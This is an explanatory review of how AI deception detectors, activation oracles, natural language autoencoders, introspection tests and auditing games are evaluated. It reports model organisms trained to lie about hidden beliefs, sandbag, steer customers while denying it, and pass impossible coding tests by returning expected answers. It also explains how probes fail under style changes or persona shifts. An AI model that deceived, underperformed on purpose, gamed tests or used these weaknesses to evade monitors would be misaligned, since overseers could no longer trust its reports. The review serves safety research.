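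Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues therefore also tested the probe on cases where nobody had told the model to deceive, as *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) notes. In one case, the model plays a trading bot that receives an illegal tip. If it trades on the tip, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can lie. The model is still playing a character, so Smith and colleagues doubt that its lies are a good guide to deliberate deception.

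The study reported a detection rate of at least 96% at a false alarm rate of 1%. When Cooney and colleagues repeated the work, they could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the published code. For a 1% false alarm rate, the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless answers exceed. The code instead pooled the individual tokens from those answers and used the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. Correcting the threshold lowered the detection rate on the study's role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%.

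The other common measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive example scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) tested probes trained on other data on two versions of the insider-trading task and on sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming. Their AUROCs were 0.874, 0.706 and 0.606, respectively. Probes trained on examples from the tasks themselves reached 0.936, 0.950 and 0.869. The activations therefore contained the information, but the original probes had learned directions that didn't carry over to these tasks. This is hard to fix for real deception because training on the target task requires labels from that task.

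### Lies of other kinds

*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) collects several types of lies and honest answers from models that researchers had prompted or trained to lie. It measures detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Guessing would score 0.5. Cooney and colleagues report that the detectors scored close to 0.5 in many settings. Goyal and colleagues, who used the same data, add that detectors failed especially often when the transcript alone didn't reveal the lie. In their own tests on types of lie that the detector hadn't seen, giving it access to more layers of the model didn't always help.

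Some of the apparent failures may come from bad labels. In one part of *Liars' Bench*, models answer multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology and chemistry under pressure not to help. A wrong answer counts as a lie if the model gets the question right without the pressure. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the answer key for the Llama 3.3 70B examples, and it disagreed with the key on 34% of the examples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. The checking model also makes mistakes, but even a perfect lie detector could score badly against labels like these.

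To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 model organisms to reason in writing about a hidden belief and then deny it in their answers. In one type, the hidden belief is that the user is a woman. If the user asks for a translation into French, the model uses feminine word endings, but when asked directly, it claims to know nothing about the user's gender. The table gives the median balanced accuracy of three detectors on these organisms, and on the same models without this training when prompted to lie.

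| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The linear probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| A probe on the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| A classifier using the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

A fourth detector, a judge that read the models' written reasoning, scored 0.82 on the trained lies, partly because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning showed what the model believed.

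The linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75, a smaller drop than in its balanced accuracy. It still scored many lies higher than honest answers, but a threshold set on ordinary text was wrong for these models. Training doesn't fully explain the failure either, because the linear probe still did no better than guessing when the researchers only prompted a model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The "did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 in that case.

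#### More data and larger probes

The best recent results come from Hollinsworth and colleagues, who assembled 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds and trained larger probes, some of which read several layers and many tokens at once. Their main test for hidden beliefs used eight model organisms, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. The most flexible probe had a median AUROC of 0.908 at telling false denials of a hidden goal from true ones. The two studies selected their cases differently, so 0.908 isn't strictly comparable with the earlier 0.75, but it suggests that narrow training data and simple probes caused part of the earlier failure.

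One comparison is particularly convincing because it rules out topic and wording as explanations for the probe's success. Two organisms deny having the same goal, but only one of them is lying. Even with the written reasoning removed to give the transcripts the same structure, the probe separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.995. It had learned from falsehoods that contradict their context, not from denials of this kind. However, the two organisms were trained differently, which may have left other traces in their activations.

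The results were worse for an organism trained to do badly at mathematics, where the AUROC was 0.63. Hollinsworth and colleagues concluded that the model probably didn't believe it had the hidden goal when they asked about it. After they put an example of its bad behaviour into the conversation, the AUROC rose to 0.93. They may well be right, but they came to doubt the label because the detector scored poorly. This is the circularity that Cooney and colleagues describe, since a label can't serve as ground truth if testers revise it when the detector's output doesn't match it.

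Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth organism themselves, to steer business customers towards a fictional company and deny doing so. The probe caught 94% of the false denials to business customers at a 2% false alarm rate. When free-tier users asked the model about the same goal, the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. The researchers suggest that the model adopts a different persona for these users, one that "believes" it has no such goal. An inspection while that persona was active would find nothing, even though the model would still steer business customers.

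### Why most alarms can be false

Detection and false alarm rates alone don't determine how likely a particular alarm is to be correct. That also depends on the base rate, the share of all responses that are deceptive. Suppose 100 of 1,000,000 responses are deceptive, and the detector catches 95% of them with a false alarm rate of 1%. It would correctly flag 95 responses and wrongly flag 9,999, so about 1% of its alarms would be correct.

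| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or about 0.9%, are correct. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each alarm would need more than 800 hours to find the correct ones. At the 1-in-20 false alarm rate from the developer's claim in the first section, the same million responses would produce 49,995 false alarms.

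In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false alarm rate and b the base rate, the share of correct alarms is

db / (db + f(1 − b))

If one response in ten were deceptive, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. Many test sets contain roughly equal numbers of lies and honest answers, so most alarms in those tests are correct. This can make a detector look much more useful than it would be in deployment.

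An alarm from the detector in the example is still informative, because it raises the probability of deception from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 100. That may justify a closer look but not an accusation. A second detector with the same error rates, applied only to the flagged responses, would leave about 90 true alarms and 100 false ones. These counts assume the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is unlikely if both were trained on the same labels.

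The false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10,500 for half the alarms to be correct. Hollinsworth and colleagues warn that false alarms may be a problem for their probes in realistic use.

The base rate of deception is also unknown, because a developer would need a reliable detector to measure it. The best they can do is assume a range of base rates and report what share of alarms would be correct at each one.

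### How much a perfect record proves

In the first section, catching all 59 deceptive cases supported a miss rate below 5%. Suppose a detector instead catches all 300 cases. A detector with a true miss rate of m catches all n independent cases with probability (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 1% and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%, but no lower.

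This upper bound is approximately 3/n. To show that a detector misses fewer than 1 case in 1,000, a developer would need about 3,000 deceptive cases without a miss. One miss among the 300 would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%. The same rule applies to false alarms, so supporting a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,500 would take about 31,500 honest cases without one.

How much a test shows about a detector's miss rate depends heavily on how many of its cases are independent. One of the tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues has 700 runs but only 14 scenarios. If 300 deceptive transcripts came from 14 scenarios, and a detector caught either all or none of the transcripts from each scenario, the sample would contain only 14 independent cases. Catching all 300 would then show only that the miss rate is below about 19%.

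Label errors also limit what the test can show. Hollinsworth and colleagues checked their training data carefully and estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong. At that rate, a test set of 300 would contain about two wrong labels, enough to make a perfect detector appear to miss cases.

As with the 59 cases, the bound applies only to cases drawn the same way, so a test on a thousand lies told on request gives little evidence of how often the detector would miss a lie the model told for its own reasons. Cooney and colleagues add that a capable model might recognise when a lie detector is being tested and tell easily detectable lies then, keeping subtler ones for real use. They don't know of any study that has directly examined this.

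### Signs of a misleading score

A high score may mean that the detector responds to topic or style rather than deception. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes with AUROCs above 0.96 on clean benchmarks became very fragile when the test data changed. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found that a change of style alone reduced probes on a 27-billion-parameter model to guessing. Kumar then trained probes on text in varied styles, and they averaged about 0.98 on styles they hadn't seen. This shows that people can fix the problem once they know which feature misled the probe. A tester can look for such features by rewriting honest and deceptive examples in each other's style.

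It also matters which model's activations the detector reads. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of tasks Gemini had carried out, but replayed those records through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and read that model's activations. The probes can only have picked up signs of deception visible in the records. Such probes may be useful for monitoring, but the test doesn't show that a probe can read the intentions of the model that acted.

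An AUROC reported without error rates is another warning sign. The *AgentDecept* probe for falsified reports had a high AUROC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a false alarm rate of 2% per harmless turn, and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. Given the base-rate calculation, anyone using such a detector would want a false alarm rate well below 1%, where AUROC is not very informative.

Testers sometimes set the threshold on the test data, which guarantees the false alarm rate they report. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this in their tests on AI agents. For each detector, they chose the score that 1% of the honest steps in the test exceeded. This is a fair way to compare detectors, but it doesn't predict how many false alarms the same threshold would produce on new tasks. They also adapted the question they asked the agent before reading its activations. In one of the two test environments,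 general questions produced too many false alarms, so they asked about "a hidden side task", which the agents did have. A developer who doesn't know what a model might be hiding can't tailor the question like this.

Leaving out hard cases also raises a score. In a test on politically sensitive questions, the same researchers used a judge to rate how deceptive each answer was, from 0 to 100, and kept only answers rated above 90 or below 10. Nearly all their probes then reached an AUROC of at least 0.98, but a detector in real use would also have to score the answers in between.

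An average over several kinds of deception can hide a complete failure on one of them. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.98 for a detector on a 70-billion-parameter model. Of the 2,928 deceptive answers in the test, 122 were spontaneous, and the rest followed an instruction to deceive. The detector was almost perfect on the instructed lies but barely distinguished the spontaneous ones from the truth. A detector that ranked every instructed lie above every truthful answer and guessed on the spontaneous lies would still score about 0.98, because spontaneous lies make up only 4% of the total.

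Finally, a detector's score may not carry over to another model or setting. Boxo and colleagues found that their probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters but were 70–80% accurate on models with more than 7 billion. Larger models aren't always easier, though. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of models that state things they believe to be false, and by Cooney and colleagues' account, probes like those of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues did poorly on one of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In the work on Gemini, Kramár and colleagues also list conversations with many turns among the changes that probes handle badly. A developer who retrains a model or puts it to a new use needs to measure the detector's error rates again.

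## Testing explanations of internal states given in words

A deception detector scores one property that its builders chose in advance. Some newer readout methods instead describe the internal state in sentences, which might include something nobody thought to look for. But language models write fluently whether or not they are right, and current methods produce many confabulations, which are fluent but false statements about a system's internal state.

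### Asking one model about another's activations

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, the target. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues introduced the name in *Activation Oracles* (2025). The oracle typically starts as a copy of the target. An inspector runs the target on some text, records its activations at one layer, and adds them to the oracle's own activations at a few placeholder tokens. The rest of the oracle's prompt is an ordinary question, such as "Is the model hiding information?"

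The researchers already know the answer to every training question. Some questions ask whether the text that produced the activations expresses a positive sentiment, and many ask for the words just before or after the recorded token. Nobody has labels for what the target model was thinking, so the method depends on the oracle's skill carrying over to questions about that.

*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) tests whether an auditor can use an oracle's confidence to decide when to believe it. Each of 20 copies of a target model has learned to give hints about one secret word without writing it, and the oracle has to name the word from the activations. The 20 words, 100 prompts for the target and three questions for the oracle gave 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. Without activations,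 an oracle could be right at most 5% of the time.

The table shows how often four oracles were right when they wrote freely and when they had to choose from the list of 20 words. The last two columns give the AUROC of two confidence measures for separating right from wrong freely written answers.

| Oracle | Right, writing freely | Right, choosing from the list | AUROC of the confidence it states | AUROC of agreement among 20 answers |
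| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 |

Asking an oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. The Gemma-2-9B oracle wrote "100" almost every time. It works much better to ask the same question 20 times, with some randomness, and use the share of the most common answer as the confidence. When the secret word was "blue", one oracle stated 100% confidence in both a right answer and a wrong one, while the agreement measure gave the right answer 75% and the wrong one 10%.

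*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) found that agreement among an oracle's sampled answers can also filter out most errors. On a secret-word task, 46.6% of the oracle's unfiltered answers were right. Among cases where at least 8 of 10 samples agreed, 94.3% were right, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold.

Oracles did best when they chose from a list, which is little help to an auditor who doesn't know what a model's hidden objective might be. A secret word is also much easier to check than a sentence about a model's motives.

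### Text inversion

An oracle can answer correctly without reading anything about the target's thinking. Suppose a model is working through a problem in modular arithmetic and is about to change its mind, and the oracle answers, "The model is uncertain about modular arithmetic." The oracle may have detected the uncertainty, or it may have recovered the words "modular arithmetic" from the activations and guessed the rest. Reconstructing the nearby text and answering from it is called text inversion. An inspector who already has the transcript learns nothing from an answer produced this way.

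Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, point out that about 600,000 of the original oracles' one million training examples require the oracle to produce nearby words. To test for text inversion, they gave a target model either a complete problem, such as one that states a swimming pool's length and width, or the same problem without the dimensions. They found 54 neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", that occur in the model's reasoning about both versions. The tokens are identical, but the model's state should differ because in one case it lacks information it needs. The oracle gave the same classification for both versions for 53 of the 54 phrases.

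In another test, the team asked the oracle why a model was about to backtrack at around 2,300 points in its reasoning about arithmetic problems. About 10% of the oracle's answers were correct and specific. About 5% remained after the team removed those that a language model could also give from the preceding text.

Those remaining answers and the secret words, which the target never writes, suggest that oracles sometimes read more than the text. Bauer and colleagues also argue that some of the poor results came from how people scored the oracles. Oracles built on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to everything, but they still give "Yes" a higher probability when it is correct. On a task about whether a user's opinion had swayed the model, one oracle was right only 50% of the time but had an AUROC of 0.83. A comparison of yes-or-no answers, like the one with the swimming pool, could miss such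 a difference in probability. But Bauer and colleagues found that their improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

An oracle can also answer from what it learned in training. Jakkli and colleagues asked one whether a Chinese model was hiding information about topics that its developer censors. The oracle answered yes, but it was a copy of the same model and had learned the same facts. Its answers sometimes revealed more about those topics when the team gave it no activations.

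### Describing an activation and rebuilding it

A natural language autoencoder needs neither questions nor answer keys. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026. It uses two further copies of the target model. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description, and the reconstructor turns the description back into an activation. (An "activation" here is the whole list of numbers at one token and layer.) Training repeats these steps:

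1. Run the target on ordinary text and record its activation at one token.
2. Insert the activation into the verbalizer's prompt in place of a token, and let the verbalizer write a few short paragraphs about it.
3. Give only those paragraphs to the reconstructor, which outputs a list of numbers.
4. Calculate the rebuilding error, which is the sum of the squared differences between the original numbers and the rebuilt ones.
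5. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce the error, and adjust the verbalizer so that it becomes more likely to write descriptions that lead to small errors.

Without training, the verbalizer and reconstructor produce nonsense, so the researchers first train both on a simpler task. They have Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and write what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of each one. The verbalizer learns to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the summaries. The verbalizer's descriptions therefore start out as imitations of guesses that Claude made from the text alone. Later training penalizes the verbalizer for drifting too far from this starting point.

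The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − (average rebuilding error) / (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

An FVE of 1 means the reconstructor rebuilds every activation exactly, and 0 is what it would get by always giving the average activation. Suppose there are two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each to the mean is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor gets (0, 1) exactly right but rebuilds (1, 0) as (0.8, 0.6), the squared errors are 0 and 0.04 + 0.36 = 0.4, which average 0.2. The FVE is then 1 − 0.2/0.5 = 0.6.

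Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an FVE of 0.3–0.4 after the initial training and 0.6–0.8 at the end. FVE doesn't measure truth, so a value of 0.7 doesn't mean that 70% of the sentences are true.

### Why accurate rebuilding doesn't make the sentences true

A verbalizer could describe every French text as German and every German text as French. The reconstructor learns from these descriptions, so it would learn to turn the word "German" into the activations for French. The rebuilding error would be as low as with the correct labels, even though every statement about the language would be false. Rebuilding error alone cannot, even in principle, distinguish the swapped labels from the correct ones, so more training on it would not fix this. The vault's two reporters posed a similar problem, because they earned the same training score.

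The initial training makes a complete swap unlikely, because the verbalizer starts with ordinary English summaries, but it doesn't determine how the descriptions change after that. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Zhang and Turner in which different starting points led to similar rebuilding accuracy but descriptions that differed in plausibility.

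Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked for a hidden code in the wording. They paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. This is good evidence that the reconstructor uses the ordinary meaning of the text. But the French and German swap would pass the same check, because paraphrasing the false statement "this text is German" preserves its meaning.

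The false statements tend to be details. One text that Lek and colleagues used explains that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description of the activation correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but the names it gave were "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". A wrong name may well help the reconstructor if the activation mainly represents that somebody's full name comes next.

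Some true and useful statements also earn the verbalizer no reward. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "the second number is 0" rules out half of these. The reconstructor has to give a single vector of length 1, as in the real method, so it might guess (1, 0). The squared error is then 0 half the time and 4 half the time, averaging 2. Without the description, the possible errors for the same guess are 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2, so the description earns no reward.

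### How many of the claims are true

Testers can at least check a description's claims about the text the target was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for Claude Opus 4.6, with another model as the judge, and found that claims about the theme were right more often than claims about details. One description correctly placed a text among Korean historical records but named a chronicle that the text didn't mention. True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

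The researchers hoped to use the reconstructor to help identify false claims, but the results were too noisy to judge individual claims. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the rebuilding error more than deleting a false one. The share of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three smaller open models and got a worse result. As the FVE rose, so did an index of confabulation, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Half of that index measures bad writing, so these correlations overstate the link between FVE and falsehood. But unsupported content, measured separately, also rose by as much as 11 percentage points.

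They also examined the four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models. Between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions were either contradicted by the source text or absent from it. Even so, a judge that saw only a description could pick the text's real continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Both findings can be true because a description can be right about a text's subject, style and direction even when every quotation in it is made up.

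These percentages measure how often the descriptions make claims the text doesn't support, not how often they are wrong about a model's thinking. A correct statement about what the target was planning would count as unsupported if the plan wasn't in the text. The judge was also a language model, and it makes mistakes. Safety proposals need claims about a model's thinking, and nobody has measured the error rate for those. The high error rates on claims that can be checked are a reason to be cautious about uncheckable ones.

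Some of the confabulation comes from the training method, so changing the method can reduce it. Lek and colleagues replaced the reconstructor with one that models the whole range of activations compatible with a description, so that statements like "the second number is 0" earn a reward. On Gemma-3-12B, 60.8% of claims were unsupported, compared with 77.8% for the standard method, and the descriptions were about equally useful.

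### Editing a description and observing the model

An experimenter can test a description of an internal state by changing that state. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model would normally end the second line with "rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break already mentioned rabbits, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme.

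The team edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into two activations, and the team subtracted one from the other to get the difference, Δ. They then added Δ to the target's real activation h at the line break, scaled by a strength α:

new activation = h + α × (length of h) × Δ / (length of Δ)

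With a large enough α, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit" and most often ended it with "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded roughly half the time. Some completions were strange, including "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". A stricter test, which replaced the original activation entirely with the rebuilt one, had no effect on Opus 4.6.

This result supports the claim that a plan for the rhyme was present at the line break, since changing it changed the rhyme. However, adding anything related to mice might simply make the word "mouse" more likely. The result also doesn't support the rest of the description, which referred to lines of verse that weren't in the prompt.

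Another experiment addresses that objection. The researchers asked the model for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and added the resulting difference at a single token. The model gave odd numbers more often than after a random change, which wouldn't be explained by the edit simply making it more likely to say "penalty". The result is fragile, though, because small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the experiment apparently doesn't replicate on Anthropic's public service.

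### Asking the model about itself

A developer could skip the extra models and ask the target what it is thinking. Conversation alone can't show whether the answer is accurate, because a model trained on a great deal of writing about minds can describe an inner state it doesn't have. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published in 2025) describes a test in which the experimenter inserts a known concept into the model's activations and asks the model whether it notices anything. The experimenter can then check the answer against what was inserted.

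Researchers insert a concept such as "bread" by recording the model's activations on prompts about bread, subtracting its activations on neutral prompts, and adding the difference to its activations while it answers. Lindsey found that models can sometimes notice and name the inserted concept. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the best layer and insertion strength, according to the research notes site Knowledge Atlas.

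In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 500 concepts, mainly on the open model Gemma 3 27B. They told the model that researchers might have injected a thought and asked whether it detected one. A false report is a "yes" in a trial without an injection.

| Version of Gemma 3 27B | Detection rate | False-report rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
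| Before training as a chatbot | About 40% | 42.3% |
| Standard chatbot | 10.8% | 0% |
| Chatbot with its tendency to refuse removed | 63.8% | 7.3% |

The model without chatbot training said yes about as often whether or not there was an injection, so its answers gave no information about whether one had occurred. The standard chatbot missed most injections but never reported one that wasn't there. Macar and colleagues suspected that developers had trained the chatbot to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction in its activations associated with refusing requests, its detection rate rose about sixfold. A chatbot's denial is therefore weak evidence that there was nothing to report.

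The false-report rate also depended on the prompt. It rose when the prompt didn't mention injections, and models confabulated when they had to answer as a character in a story.

Models detect an injected concept more easily than they identify it. The standard chatbot detected the concept and named it correctly in 4.6% of trials, and the altered one did so in 24.1%, so both usually failed to name the concept correctly when they detected it. Macar and colleagues traced detection and naming to largely separate mechanisms in different layers. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) and found that models often detect that something is there but wrongly guess common, concrete words such as "apple".

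These experiments show that some self-reports depend on internal states, which conversation alone could not have shown. However, a vector added by an experimenter is an unusual disturbance, and a model that can detect one may not be able to report its own intentions. Also, if only one conversation in 100 contained an injection, about 8% of the altered chatbot's reports of an injection would be correct. The tests also gave the model no reason to lie.

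#### What a model can put into words

Even an honest model may be able to report only part of what happens inside it. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic argued that a small set of a model's internal representations is available for report and deliberate reasoning, while most of its processing is not. The term "global workspace" comes from a theory of the human brain in which conscious thoughts are the ones that many brain processes can use.

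The team found these representations by measuring how each activation affects the model's later words, averaged over many contexts. A concept belongs to the workspace if the model is ready to put it into words. Once "France" is in the workspace, the model can use it to recall the capital, the currency or the continent. When the researchers blocked the workspace, the model still conversed normally but lost more complex abilities.

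If this is right, a model asked about the rest of its processing would say nothing or confabulate. It isn't clear how far this limit on the model's own reports extends to outside tools. A separately trained verbalizer might describe things that the target model can't. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that some information may be impossible to describe in words, such as the trigger for a behaviour secretly planted in a model. The explanations their method produces can also miss things that are easy to put into words. In one test, the model's suspicion that it was being evaluated appeared less often in the explanations than in its own writing.

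A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is output, so it may leave out what influenced the model. It is still useful evidence because a transformer can do only a limited number of steps in sequence before it has to produce a token, so a longer line of reasoning has to pass through the written text. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates that the limit for Gemma 3 27B is at most 11,662 simple operations. A short deceptive plan may not need to pass through the text, and the argument fails for designs that pass long lists of numbers from step to step instead of words. Training can also make the text less readable. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra had become harder to monitor.

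### When to accept an explanation

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) advises people to read explanations for their themes and to corroborate them by independent methods. Suppose that an explanation of a coding model's activations says the model knows a test failed, while the model reports that it passed. A developer could check the explanation in this order:

1. Find out what the transcript alone would suggest. Give it to an ordinary language model and ask the same question, and if the tool is an oracle, also run it without activations. If the same claim comes back, the tool may have added nothing.
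2. Look for repetition. Generate several explanations at each of the neighbouring tokens, keep the themes that recur, and discard names and quotations that appear once. A tool can also repeat a mistake. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, "10" and "12" came up every time, even when the answer was −8,369.
3. Intervene. Change "failed" to "passed" in the explanation, add the resulting difference to the model's activations, and predict beforehand what should happen. For instance, the model should become less likely to go back and repair the code. Compare the effect with that of a random change of the same size.
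4. Find an independent source. The log may show that the model opened the error message. When explanations suggested why an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, researchers found the faulty training data that confirmed it. Another tool trained on the same summaries would be much weaker confirmation.

An explanation that has passed only the first two checks is a good reason to investigate. If the intervention works as predicted, the developer has evidence that the model uses something like the state described, and can then check the log to see whether the test really failed. Some claims, such as that the model suspects it is being tested, can't be checked against an independent source. The developer can still vary the situation in ways that should raise or lower the suspicion and see whether the explanations change to match. This can show that a model is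 more suspicious in one situation than in another, but not how suspicious it is.

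## Comparing internal access with tests of behaviour alone

An accurate explanation of a model's activations is of little use if a developer could learn the same thing by asking the model a few well-chosen questions. Reading internal states takes more access and more computing power than asking questions. A proposal that relies on reading internal states therefore needs evidence that doing so finds flaws that tests of behaviour miss. Researchers usually get this evidence from auditing games.

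### How an auditing game works

One team trains a model to have a flaw and keeps the flaw secret from an investigator, who examines the model and reports what seems to be wrong. The team knows the flaw, so it can mark the report right or wrong. To measure how much a tool helps, the team repeats the test with and without it, using the same investigator. If the investigator finds the flaw in 30 tests out of 100 by chatting with the model, and in 45 out of 100 when they can also read its activations, reading activations raises the success rate by 15 percentage points.

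In the first such study, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams of researchers to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective. They used methods including searching the training data, prompting the model to behave in revealing ways, and using a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. Four teams are too few to measure what any one tool adds, and people who have learned the answer can't repeat the investigation. Later that year, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the teams with AI agents, which can repeat it any number of times.

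### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended the game to 56 models. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and gave each copy one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some, such as flattering the user, show up in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain circumstances. One model favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. A third, given an impossible programming problem, writes code that returns the expected test answers and presents it as a complete solution.

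The team planted each of fourteen behaviours in two ways. They trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which the model had shown the behaviour. Many of the resulting models confessed when asked, so the team also trained them not to, again in two ways. The milder training had the model imitate conversations from which another model had removed the confession. The stronger training also used the original confessions as examples of what not to write. These combinations produced 56 models.

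The investigator was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to list ten guesses, and it succeeded if a judge model found the planted behaviour among them. Each configuration was run 16 times on each model, so every overall success rate comes from 896 runs.

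| What the investigator had besides chat | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Choosing how the target's answer begins, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of those three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated test of behaviour | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

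The three best tools are all black-box. The first, text completion, has the target continue raw text outside the chat format. The second has the target write what the user might say next, and the third supplies the first words of the target's answer. The tools helped only when a helper model wrote many varied inputs, ran them and returned the results.

The five white-box tools were sparse autoencoders, activation oracles, two kinds of steering and the logit lens, which translates a middle layer's activations directly into likely next words. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to push the model towards honesty or confessing. The next table compares the average success rate with these tools to the rate with chat alone.

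| How the team planted the behaviour | Training against confession | Effect of white-box tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Documents | Milder | Up from 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Conversations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

White-box tools therefore helped on average with only one group of models, which was also the easiest to audit. Text completion with a helper succeeded 86.6% of the time on that group. One behaviour in the group was scepticism about AI regulation, which the investigator found in 1 of 16 runs by chatting, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with an activation oracle and 15 with each of two black-box tools. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's researchers, but the investigator exposed the flattery in 15 of 16 runs with the second black-box tool.

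The team had used six of the 14 models in the easiest group, including the one that was sceptical about regulation, to develop its tools. This may have inflated the 6.7-point gain a little. The average also covers only 14 behaviours, so a few of them could account for most of the gain.

The text completion result has a similar weakness. A model that learned about its flaw from documents is likely to reproduce parts of them when it continues raw text. Text completion had success rates of 86.6% and 82.6% on the two groups trained on documents, so given its overall rate of 58.0%, it averaged only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. In the hardest group, where the team combined conversations with the stronger training against confession, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 points.

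A developer could also train a model to describe its own flaws. *WaXup* (2026) tested this on smaller versions of the AuditBench models. The training raised the share of self-reports that revealed the hidden behaviour from roughly 15% to 20%, a gain of 4.7 percentage points over the baseline.

### Why a tool can find evidence without helping

The investigator could always chat, so it could have ignored an unhelpful tool. When a tool lowered its success rate, the investigator had probably handled the evidence badly. Sheshadri and colleagues found three ways this happened.

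Investigator agents often didn't make full use of their tools. In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it. When the agent could choose how the target's answer began, it often supplied words that the target would probably have written anyway.

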